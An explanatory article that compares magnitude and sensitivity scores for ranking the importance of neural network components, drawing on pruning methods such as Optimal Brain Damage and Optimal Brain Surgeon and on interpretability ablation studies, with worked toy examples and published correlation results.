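# Magnitude and Sensitivity as Measures of Importance: What Neural Network Pruning Teaches Interpretability

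## What does it mean for one part of a neural network to be important?

Neural network pruning means removing parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. A large network has millions or billions of parts, too many for researchers in either field to examine one by one. So they give every part a score, sort the parts by score, and work from one end of the list.

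Some importance scores measure size, such as how large a weight is or how strongly a neuron responds. Others measure sensitivity, or how much the network's output would change if the part changed. Choosing between them is an old problem. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* proposed a measure of the "relevance" of single units, intended both to help people understand what a network does and to identify units that could be removed.

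### A network small enough to write out

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. In the Stanford teaching slides *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, Nerrise (2026) works through a network with two input numbers, three "hidden" neurons and one output, the probability that the input belongs to class 1. Each hidden neuron multiplies the two inputs by two numbers of its own and adds the products. If the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it; otherwise it outputs zero. The output neuron multiplies these three results by three more numbers, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability.

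The multipliers are the network's *weights*. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The numbers that the neurons pass on are *activations*, which differ from input to input. The *loss* measures how wrong the output is. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so a confident correct answer has a loss near zero. A *gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes when some number in the network changes slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds them for all weights and activations in one backward sweep. Training uses the gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss falls.

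In an invented example, the three hidden neurons have input weights (1, 1), (2, −0.5) and (−1, 0), their weights to the output are 0.1, 1 and 3, and the constant is zero. The inputs A = (1, 2) and B = (−1, 2) both belong to class 1. On A, the activations are 3, 1 and 0, the weighted total is 1.3, the probability is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. On B, the activations are 1, 0 and 1 and the loss is 0.04. The gradient for neuron 2's activation on A is −0.21, so raising that activation by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.002.

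Which neuron matters most? One way to find out is *ablation*: disable a neuron, leave everything else alone, and compute the loss again.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on A and on B | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Weight to the output | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rise in loss on A, neuron set to zero | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Rise in loss on B, neuron set to zero | 0.005 | 0 | 0.60 |
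| Average rise, neuron set to zero | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Average rise, neuron set to its mean activation | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Neuron 1 is the most active of the three, but setting it to zero does the least damage, because the output neuron multiplies its activation by only 0.1. Strong activation and importance are therefore different properties. Whether they go together in real networks has to be tested empirically, since this example has only three neurons and made-up weights.

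### How pruning works

Nearly all pruning methods follow one recipe, which *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) traces to work by Han and colleagues in 2015. Engineers train the network until it stops improving, score each part, and remove the parts with the lowest scores. This lowers accuracy, so they train the remaining weights further (*retraining*, or fine-tuning) to recover some of it. They often repeat the scoring, removal and retraining several times. *Formal Algorithms for Model Efficiency* (2025) lays out a generic procedure in which scoring and removal are required but retraining is optional.

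The parts can vary greatly in size. In *unstructured* pruning, each part is a single weight. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) explains that engineers usually remove weights with a *mask*, a record of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep, and hold the mask fixed during retraining. In very large models, where a mask entry for every weight is a burden, they set the unwanted weights to zero directly. The remaining weights are scattered irregularly, so ordinary hardware gains little speed from the pruning.

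*Structured* pruning removes whole units: neurons, attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text), or filters (small blocks of weights that an image network slides across a picture, each producing one "feature map"). This leaves a smaller regular network that runs faster on any machine. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, cut a flower classifier to 41% of its feature maps. It ran 1.9 times as fast on an ordinary processor, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.8%. But at the same fraction removed, structured pruning typically leaves a less accurate network than unstructured pruning does, according to *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023), because removing whole units allows fewer choices. *Semi-structured* pruning is a compromise that,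 for instance, zeroes at least two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some graphics chips can exploit.

We call anything we can score and remove a *component*, whether it is a weight, neuron, filter, head or learned feature.

### The removal effect

The quantity that matters most here, shown in the last rows of the table above, is the *removal effect* of a component. It is the loss with the component removed minus the loss with it in place, with nothing else changed. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, define Mozer and Smolensky's relevance this way. Molchanov and colleagues call a ranking by the removal effect the "oracle" and distinguish two versions. The signed version treats a component as an excellent candidate for removal if removing it lowers the loss. The absolute version counts any change in the loss, up or down, as a sign of importance. In their bird-recognition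 network, the absolute version kept accuracy higher as more components were removed, apparently because many large changes add up to instability, even when each one is helpful on its own.

Researchers don't always measure the removal effect, mainly because it requires a separate run over the data for each component. VGG-16, the image network in that experiment, has 4,224 feature maps, and finding the best *set* to remove would mean trying 2 to the power of 4,224 combinations. Researchers therefore use scores that take less computation. A *magnitude score* measures only size, such as the absolute value of a weight or the average strength of an activation. A *sensitivity score* uses gradients or the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing a component without removing it. The removal effect is the standard for judging both scores because it measures what happens when the component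 is actually removed.

To be useful, a score only needs to predict the order of the components' removal effects, not their sizes. *Rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Suppose five components have the removal effects below, and two scores, X and Y, rank them as follows.

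| Component | Removal effect | True rank | Rank by X | Rank by Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.20 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Spearman's coefficient is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1)), where N is the number of components and d is the difference between a component's two ranks. In X, A is off by two ranks and B and C by one each, so the squares add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Kendall's coefficient compares pairs of components. Eight of the ten pairs are in the right order in X and two are in the wrong order, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Y has the same coefficients, 0.7 and 0.6, but its errors are at the other end of the list.

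### What the removal effect depends on

The measured effect of removing a component depends on at least four choices by the researcher, so a claim that some neuron or head "matters" is incomplete unless it states those choices.

Importance depends first on the data. Neuron 3 above is idle on input A but indispensable on input B. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for this kind of specialisation in five language models and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they collected the components that scored in the top tenth on at least half of 1,000 examples, set them all to zero, and measured the drop in accuracy. Because removing a tenth of almost anything does some harm, they also removed random sets of the same size and make-up for comparison. When the components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, removing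 a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the sets for other tasks, or 5.4 points more under a different scoring method. When the components were single neurons, a task's own set mattered far more to it than any other set. So a block that is "important for addition" may be important for everything, and whether importance is specific to a task can depend on the size of the component.

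A part's importance also depends on the quantity one measures. Pruning researchers mostly use the overall loss. Interpretability researchers more often pick one behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", and then choose a scale for measuring it. A language model first computes a raw score for each possible next word, called a *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including at least one measure close to the logits, such as the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary". Accuracy doesn't change until the top answer does. Probability does, but the same change in logit difference can move it by very different amounts. With two possible answers, one extra unit of logit difference raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.996.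 *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

Outsiders tend to overlook the choice of what to put in the component's place. Zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may never have received it in training. Common alternatives are the component's mean activation and its activation on some other input. In the toy network, switching from zero to the mean takes neuron 3 from the most important of the three neurons to the least. The ranking also changes in real models, though less drastically. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) points out that a replacement value deletes information about the input, which is the effect one wants to measure, but may also "spoof" the rest of the network by feeding it false or incoherent information. To keep spoofing small,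 Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, an early language model, this constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, and 33.0% as much as the mean. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with a reference ranking, which used replacements from a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation with that reference was 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for the mean and 0.907 for their constant.

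A score based on size would rate a neuron that outputs 5 on every input highly, but replacing that neuron's output with its mean changes nothing. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that, if the loss curves equally for all units in a layer, units should be ranked under mean replacement by how much their activations vary, regardless of their size.

Finally, a part's importance depends on whether the rest of the network is allowed to adapt. Retraining is a drastic form of adaptation because it changes the weights. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) pruned a mid-sized image classifier in many ways and found a rank correlation of 0.02 between the loss right after pruning and the accuracy after retraining.

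But some adjustment happens even with the weights frozen. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later components then contribute 0.3 more. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same effect for whole attention layers. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the network is not detecting the loss and responding to it. They gradually weakened a key signal in four language models and measured 81 later directions, mostly single neurons. Of these, 68 changed in proportion to the signal, and 52 of the 68 already opposed it in the intact model, so their opposition shrank as the signal did.

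Spoofing inflates the removal effect, and self-repair shrinks it. A small removal effect is therefore weak evidence that a component was doing nothing. When the effect is measured by zeroing the component, much of a large effect may come from the zeros themselves.

### Two ends of the list

Scores X and Y have identical rank correlations but suit different purposes. An engineer who wants to remove two components should use X, which correctly picks D and E. Y picks C and D, and if the effects simply add, removing those raises the loss by 0.25, compared with 0.06 for D and E. Someone who wants to find the two most important components should use Y, because X picks B and C and misses A, the most important of the five.

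Pruning requires the bottom of the importance ranking to be right. If an engineer removes half of a network, the order of the remaining half doesn't matter. Interpretability depends on a small number of components at the top, since a person has to read the result. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) concentrates on sets of at most 200 features because people understand larger sets, such as 400 or more, less well. A high rank correlation over thousands of components is therefore reassuring to an engineer but rather weak evidence that the first hundred are ranked correctly.

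Pruning and circuit discovery use overlapping techniques. ACDC, the method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), deletes connections one after another for as long as the model can still do a chosen task, which closely resembles pruning. But its purpose is to find the connections the model uses for the task, and the resulting networks generally run slower than the original. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) makes the same distinction, since its goal is a minimal subnetwork for one particular behaviour and efficiency is secondary.

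The other difference is that a pruned network can be retrained. It only has to work after retraining, so an engineer may remove a component that was doing a great deal, provided the remaining weights can learn to do it instead. Interpretability aims to explain the model as it stands, so retraining would defeat the purpose. Li and Janson's definition therefore requires ablation to change the component's value while holding every other part of the model fixed. A score that does well in pruning with retraining may do so by finding replaceable components, and the network can still rely on those components before it is retrained.

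Pruning without retraining is much closer to the interpretability case. It is common for large language models, which are expensive to retrain. Feng and colleagues point out that methods that estimate the effect of removal do beat simple weight magnitude in this setting.

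## How do magnitude and sensitivity scores follow from the same formula?

Magnitude and sensitivity scores both come from one formula for how the loss changes when the weights change. Each score keeps different terms of the formula, and the terms it drops show when it ranks the weights correctly.

### The loss near a trained network

A hiker who knows the slope and curvature of the ground underfoot can guess the height of the ground one step away. A Taylor series does the same for any smooth function. Suppose an engineer changes each weight q of a trained network by a small amount δ_q. Up to second order, the loss changes by

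ΔL ≈ Σ g_q δ_q + ½ Σ H_qq δ_q² + ½ Σ H_qr δ_q δ_r,

where the last sum runs over pairs of different weights. Here g_q is the gradient for weight q. The curvature H_qq is the rate at which that gradient itself changes as weight q changes, and H_qr is the rate at which it changes as another weight, r, changes. All these second derivatives together form a square table, the *Hessian*, with one row and one column per weight.

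Deleting a weight of size w_q means changing it by −w_q and leaving the others alone. The interaction terms then vanish, because only one weight moves:

removal effect ≈ −g_q w_q + ½ H_qq w_q².

The formula is exact if the loss is a quadratic function of the weights. Otherwise it leaves out third-order and higher terms, which matter more the further the weight is from zero. The same expansion works with activations in place of weights.

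### Skeletonization and the first-order term

Mozer and Smolensky first considered the obvious magnitude score for a unit, the size of its outgoing weights, and gave four reasons it can mislead. The effects of several large weights may cancel. The units that receive the signal may already be near their maximum output, so extra input barely changes it. Those receiving units may have only weak outgoing connections. And the unit being scored may give nearly the same output all the time.

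They wanted to use the effect of removal instead, without measuring it one unit at a time. They imagined a gate on every unit, a number α that multiplies the unit's output, so that the unit works normally at α = 1 and is removed at α = 0. They computed the slope of the error at α = 1 and assumed that the error follows this straight line down to α = 0. Backpropagation computes the slopes for all units without changing any gate.

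By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the gate is the unit's activation times the gradient with respect to that activation. Reversing the sign of this product gives the estimated effect of removing the unit, which is the first term of the Taylor formula. For a single weight, the matching score is the absolute value of the product of the weight and its gradient.

One test used a small network with four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Input A alone was enough to solve the task. Averaged over 100 training runs, the weights on the inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, so they only reflected the correlations. The removal effect was 5.36 for A and close to zero for the other three. The gate estimates were 0.46 for A and at most 0.03 in absolute value for the rest. They greatly underestimated the damage but still identified the right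 input.

The three-neuron network from the previous section shows where a straight-line estimate is inaccurate. These are the average estimates over inputs A and B, next to the actual effects of setting each neuron to zero.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Estimate with curvature added | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Actual rise in loss | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

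The first-order estimate wrongly ranks neuron 2 above neuron 3. On input B the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.96, so the slope of the loss is small. Yet removing neuron 3 lowers that probability to 0.52. Adding the curvature term corrects the order by a narrow margin, but the estimate for neuron 3 is still only about half its true effect.

Mozer and Smolensky ran into the same flatness. They trained a network whose output should be on if the first two inputs are on or, as an exception, if all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learned the rule and another learned the exception. With the usual squared error, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, although the rule unit accounts for fifteen of the sixteen cases. The slope of the squared error shrinks towards zero as the output approaches its target, and the network learns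 the exception last, so the exception dominated the estimate. They kept training with squared error but computed relevance from the absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink. The estimates became 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

### Optimal Brain Damage and the curvature term

The flatness becomes total at the end of training. At a minimum of the training loss every gradient is zero, so the first-order score is zero for every weight and ranks nothing. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, used the next term of the series. They made three simplifying assumptions:

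- Training has converged, so the gradient term is zero.
- The damage from deleting several weights is the sum of the damages from deleting each one, so the interaction terms don't matter.
- The loss is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms don't matter.

They called the remaining term, ½ H_qq w_q², the *saliency* of the weight. It is never negative, because the loss can't curve downwards at a minimum. They presented it as a step beyond the approximation that "magnitude equals saliency".

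For example, a linear model might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two uncorrelated inputs with mean zero, using the weights that minimize the mean squared error. The three assumptions hold exactly because the loss is quadratic, has no interaction terms, and is at its minimum. The curvature H_qq is twice the variance of input q, so the saliency is the variance times the squared weight.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
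|---|---|---|
| Value of the weight | 2 | 0.5 |
| Variance of its input | 1 | 100 |
| Squared size | 4 | 0.25 |
| Removal effect | 4 | 25 |

Magnitude pruning would delete weight 2, which is small only because its input is large, even though it contributes more than six times as much to the prediction as weight 1.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the saliency score on a network that read handwritten postcode digits. The network had 2,578 adjustable weights, so its full Hessian had over six million entries, but the score needs only the diagonal, which they computed with a backward pass much like backpropagation. Deleting weights by saliency raised the training error significantly less than deleting them by magnitude, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies predicted the increase in error well for up to about 800 deletions,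 or 30% of the weights, but underestimated it after that. They attributed the gap to interactions between weights, which the score neglects and which become more numerous with each deletion, and to higher-order terms, which grow as larger weights are deleted.

They also used the scores to understand the network. Charts of the saliencies in an earlier network with 10,000 weights showed that it could do without whole groups of weights, and they removed its second-to-last layer. The squared error on the training data rose tenfold, but the network misread a smaller share of the test digits.

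Computing only the diagonal of the Hessian is practical, although Gupta and Agrawal (2020), in *Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text*, call Hessian-based pruning computationally prohibitive. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, timed the Optimal Brain Damage scores, which use only the diagonal, for ResNet-18, an image network with 12 million weights. On a batch of 128 images, the scores took 155 milliseconds, compared with 142 for running the network and about 3 for magnitude scores.

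The assumptions are a more serious difficulty. In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) point out that engineers often stop training early, or add random noise to it, to keep the network from memorising its data, so there is no reason to expect a zero gradient. They therefore kept both terms and scored each weight by the absolute value of −g_q w_q + ½ H_qq w_q². Since the formula holds only near the current weights, they also pruned in up to 140 small steps, recomputing the scores at each one, which drastically reduced the change in the loss. With small steps, the first-order score did about as well as the score with both terms, because the network is no longer at a minimum after the first few weights are removed, and its gradients become informative again.

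*Selection Plateau and a Sparsity-Dependent Hierarchy of Pruning Features* (2026) uses the same reasoning to predict which terms matter at different levels of pruning. It argues informally that the first-order term dominates when few weights are removed, the second-order term catches up as the total change grows, and third-order terms matter at extreme levels of pruning. This assumes that the gradient is clearly different from zero. In a fully converged network, the gradient is approximately zero, so the second-order term is the leading term.

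Interactions between weights can make either score misleading. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a study of language models' tendency to agree with their users, uses the same expansion and warns that a first-order ranking can miss weights that matter only jointly. Removing only a small share of the weights doesn't avoid this problem, because those weights may interact strongly.

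### Optimal Brain Surgeon and the other weights

Now suppose the two inputs of the linear model each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the first weight is 1. If the engineer deletes this weight and freezes the other, the loss rises by 1. But the second input carries nearly the same information as the first, so the engineer can make up for most of the deletion by adjusting the second weight. The best adjustment is to increase it by 0.9, which limits the rise in loss to 0.19.

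Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, built this adjustment into the score. Like Le Cun and colleagues, they assumed a converged network and a quadratic loss, but they kept the interactions. Their problem was to find the set of changes δ that raises the loss least while bringing weight q to zero. In matrix notation, that means minimising ½ δᵀHδ under the condition δ_q = −w_q. Such problems have a standard solution by Lagrange multipliers:

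1. Add the condition to the loss with an unknown multiplier λ, which gives ½ δᵀHδ + λ(δ_q + w_q).
2. Set the derivative with respect to δ to zero. The result is δ = −λ H⁻¹e_q, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and e_q is a vector with a one in position q and zeros elsewhere.
3. Choose λ so that the condition holds. This requires λ = w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq.
4. Put the solution back into the loss. The increase is w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq).

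The last expression is the Optimal Brain Surgeon score, and δ is the adjustment to every remaining weight. In the example, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/(2 × 0.19), so the score is 0.19, as expected. When the Hessian has no interaction terms, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/H_qq and the formula reduces to the Optimal Brain Damage score. With interactions, the new score can be lower but not higher, because leaving the other weights unchanged is always an allowed adjustment.

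Hassibi and Stork found large interaction terms in every problem they examined. They showed this most clearly with a nine-weight network that computes "exclusive or", whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still solved the problem, and retraining could not fix the other two. From other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes deleted the correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. Hassibi and Stork called it "wishful thinking" to expect retraining to correct many wrong deletions.

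Using Optimal Brain Surgeon, Hassibi and Stork reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without losing accuracy on three benchmark tasks with logical rules. They also cut a network that learns to pronounce English text from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. These larger tests compared pruned networks with unpruned ones, so they don't show how well magnitude pruning would have done. A follow-up by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues compared Optimal Brain Surgeon with Optimal Brain Damage on networks whose training had stopped when error on unseen data was lowest. Optimal Brain Surgeon lowered the test error further, but Optimal Brain Damage did not.

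The inverse Hessian is hard to compute. For ResNet-18, the Hessian would have about 144 trillion entries. Hassibi and Stork built up the inverse one training example at a time, using products of first derivatives in place of true second derivatives. Many later methods use a similar substitute, the Fisher information matrix. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) argues that this matrix is too inaccurate for the interaction terms and shows how to calculate them directly.

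*Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes another way to simplify the problem, which is to try to preserve each layer's output instead of the final loss. The Hessian then depends only on how the layer's inputs vary together, as in the linear model. This shortcut also makes the method computationally feasible for large language models.

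The Optimal Brain Surgeon score therefore estimates the damage that remains after the best possible adjustment, rather than the removal effect. In the example, the right figure is 1 for someone who wants to know how much the current model relies on the weight, and 0.19 for an engineer who will let the model adapt.

An engineer also can't add up the scores to find the effect of deleting several weights. Suppose both weights in the example are 1. Each has a removal effect of 1 and an Optimal Brain Surgeon score of 0.19, but deleting both raises the loss by 3.8. If they are deleted in turn, the first deletion raises the loss by 0.19 and increases the remaining weight to 1.9, so the second raises the loss by another 3.61. If the weights are instead 1 and −1, their contributions largely cancel, and deleting both raises the loss by only 0.2. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) stresses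 that the derivation covers the removal of one weight at a time, with a new Hessian after each removal. Redundant parts of a circuit pose the same problem for interpretability.

Such interactions also occur between whole neurons. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* reports that interaction terms made up an average of 85% of the Hessian's total mass within random blocks of 32 neurons in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier. Each block has 31 times as many interaction terms as diagonal terms, so a typical interaction term was smaller than a typical diagonal term, and the interactions mattered because there were so many of them.

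### When magnitude gives the right ranking

If every weight has the same curvature c and the weights do not interact, both second-order scores reduce to ½ c w_q², so ranking by either score is the same as ranking by magnitude. Hassibi and Stork stated this equal-curvature condition and concluded that it did not hold in their networks.

| Score | Formula | What it drops, besides the third-order terms |
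|---|---|---|
| First-order | g_q × w_q, without its sign | Curvature and interactions |
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½ H_qq w_q² | The gradient and interactions |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq) | The gradient |
| Magnitude | w_q² | The gradient, interactions and differences in curvature |

The condition is stricter than necessary for ranking weights correctly. Under Optimal Brain Damage, a smaller weight ranks above a larger one only if the ratio of their curvatures exceeds the square of the ratio of their sizes. In the first linear example, one weight was four times as large as the other, so magnitude would have given the right order for any curvature ratio below 16, but the ratio was 100. If one weight is ten times as large as another, the curvature ratio must exceed 100 to reverse their order. Magnitude can therefore separate very large weights from very small ones even when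 curvature varies a lot, and it is least reliable among weights of similar size.

Laurent and colleagues derive magnitude pruning in a different way. To keep each pruning step small, they add a penalty proportional to w_q² to every score. As the penalty grows, it outweighs the other terms, and pruning by any of the scores becomes magnitude pruning. On this reading, magnitude is a fallback for when the weights have to move too far for the gradient and curvature to be reliable.

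### Changing the scale without changing the function

Whether weights have equal curvature depends partly on arbitrary choices of unit. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a linear model with weights of 10 and 0.1. If someone converts the second input from metres to kilometres, its values shrink a thousandfold and its weight grows to 100 to compensate. The predictions stay the same, but magnitude pruning now deletes the first weight instead of the second. The proposed remedy is to divide each weight by its statistical uncertainty, which changes with the units in the same way.

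Li, Sattar and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning*, proved the general statement for linear models. They compared the removal effect, the squared magnitude, and the Hessian score of Optimal Brain Damage. Multiplying an input by s divides its best weight by s and that weight's squared magnitude by s². The curvature grows by s², so the Hessian score stays the same. The removal effect also stays the same, and it equals the Hessian score when the inputs are uncorrelated. In the first linear example, measuring input 2 in units ten times as large would give it a variance of 1 and a weight of 5. All curvatures would then be equal, and the weight's squared magnitude would be 25, the same as its removal effect.

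An engineer can standardise the inputs of a linear model before training, but there are no natural units inside a neural network. Many networks use ReLU neurons, like those in the three-neuron example. If one multiplies all the incoming weights of such a neuron by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, the network's output stays the same for every input.

Neuron 1 in the example had incoming weights (1, 1), an outgoing weight of 0.1 and an activation of 3 on input A. If we change its incoming weights to (0.1, 0.1) and its outgoing weight to 1, the network still computes the same function. But the neuron's activation on A falls to 0.3, below neuron 2's activation of 1, so neuron 1 is no longer the most active. The problem therefore affects scores based on activation strength as well as those based on weight size.

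Both versions compute the same function, so removing the weight has the same effect in each. The three sensitivity scores in the table are also the same. When a weight grows by a factor of s, its gradient shrinks by s, its curvature shrinks by s² and its entry in the inverse Hessian grows by s², so the factors cancel in each formula. Gonon and colleagues note that this holds in theory but not in practical implementations.

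They also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied random rescalings that left the network's function unchanged. Magnitude pruning then selected a different mask, and test accuracy dropped sharply. Their own score for a weight takes every path from input to output that runs through it, multiplies the absolute weights along each path, and adds up the products. The score uses only the sizes of the weights, with no data or gradients, yet rescaling doesn't change it because it covers whole paths rather than single weights. On the network as trained, though, their score and plain magnitude gave the same accuracy after retraining, with anything from 10% to 80% of the weights removed.

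*Causal Mechanism Reduction* reports a similar test on the last hidden layer of two image classifiers. The experiment selected the better half of the units, rescaled each unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, and selected half again. For the smaller classifier, the overlap between the two selections, as a share of all units in either, was 0.36 for magnitude and 0.35 for activation variance, close to the roughly 0.33 expected from two random halves. Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights gave the same selection every time.

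Both tests applied the rescaling artificially, and ordinary training doesn't produce such extremes. Many engineers train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of all squared weights. This penalty is smallest for the equivalent version of a ReLU neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. Weight decay therefore pulls each neuron towards this balanced version, which makes magnitudes more comparable across neurons but doesn't make their curvatures equal.

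### Weights that shrink as they become more important

So far, rescaling the inputs has changed the weights but not the function the model learns. Li and colleagues show that it can change the function too when a model has more weights than training examples, as large neural networks often do. Many different sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the scale of the inputs influences which set training finds.

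The smallest case has one training example with two inputs, both equal to 1, and a correct output of 2. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is (1, 1), and each weight has a removal effect of 1. Multiplying the first input by 3 and retraining gives (0.6, 0.2), so the first input now contributes 1.8 of the total of 2. Its weight has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, while its removal effect has risen from 1 to 3.24. The retrained model will also make different predictions on new data than the original.

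Li and colleagues studied this with 1,000 weights and 600 examples, and rescaled the inputs belonging to the most important tenth of the weights. With no rescaling, magnitude and the Hessian score performed alike. When they multiplied those inputs by 5, pruning by the Hessian score improved at every level. Magnitude pruning failed drastically when it kept only a few weights, because it removed important weights that had become small. When they halved the inputs, both methods got worse, and the Hessian score did worse than magnitude. Training had made the model rely too little on the inputs that mattered for new data, so the Hessian score, which accurately measured what the model relied on, undervalued the weights on those inputs.

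The same reversal occurs in a neural network with one hidden layer. Li and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Before training, they multiplied the random starting weights of the input layer by a number λ and divided those of the output layer by λ, so all the networks started out computing the same function. Weights move only a little during training in networks this wide, so the layer that started with small weights still had small weights at the end.

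The researchers measured a layer's importance by resetting it to its starting weights after training and recording how much the loss rose. Setting the whole layer to zero would not have measured its importance, because that blocks all signal through the network. The layer with the smaller weights accounted for most of what the network had learned. This was the output layer when λ was large and the input layer when λ was small.

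A large λ makes the hidden neurons respond more strongly, which increases the gradients for the output weights. It also shrinks the output weights, which weakens the gradients that pass back through them to the input layer. Gradient descent therefore makes most of its progress in the output layer. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the group of weights along which the loss curves more steeply does more of the learning ("larger Hessian wins more").

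Pruning by magnitude failed badly in these networks. It removed the whole output layer as λ grew, and eventually the whole input layer as λ shrank. Pruning by the Hessian score kept a stable share of both layers throughout. Pruning each layer separately would also prevent the loss of a whole layer. Magnitude was competitive with the Hessian score at λ = 1, where a standard initialization gives the two layers weights of similar size.

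## How well does weight magnitude match the damage done by removal?

The formulas show when magnitude can go wrong, but not how often it does in networks trained for real tasks. The direct test is to measure the effect of each removal and check how closely each score reproduces the order of those effects. The best-known tests date from 2016 to 2019 and use image networks. A few newer ones use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

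### Removing one filter at a time

In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) tested three image networks trained on ImageNet. They set each filter to zero in turn, without retraining, and measured the loss on a few thousand images. They recorded the square of the change in loss, which ranks the filters in the same order as the absolute version of the 2016 oracle.

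They compared this reference ranking with several scores that take less computation. Two of these scores measure size, using the magnitude of either a filter's weights or its scale factor in *batch normalisation*. This step comes after the filter, brings each feature map to a standard range and then multiplies it by the scale factor, which is learned. For their own first-order score, they put a gate like Mozer and Smolensky's after batch normalisation and squared the slope of the loss with respect to the gate. They also tested the first-order score from their 2016 study, which multiplies a layer's outputs by their gradients. These are the Spearman correlations with the reference ranking over all layers.

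| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11-BN | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |
| Batch-normalisation scale | 0.807 | 0.257 | 0.597 |
| First-order, gate after batch normalisation | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| First-order, 2016 version | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |

On DenseNet-201, Kendall's coefficient for weight magnitude was 0.208, which means that magnitude put about 60% of filter pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate score got about 91% right. When the researchers recomputed the reference ranking on test images instead of training images, the correlations changed by 0.04 on average and the methods ranked in the same order.

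Magnitude was informative in all three networks, but nobody could have predicted how informative. Weight magnitude did well on VGG11-BN, where the batch-normalisation scale was nearly useless, but the scale was the better guide on the other two networks.

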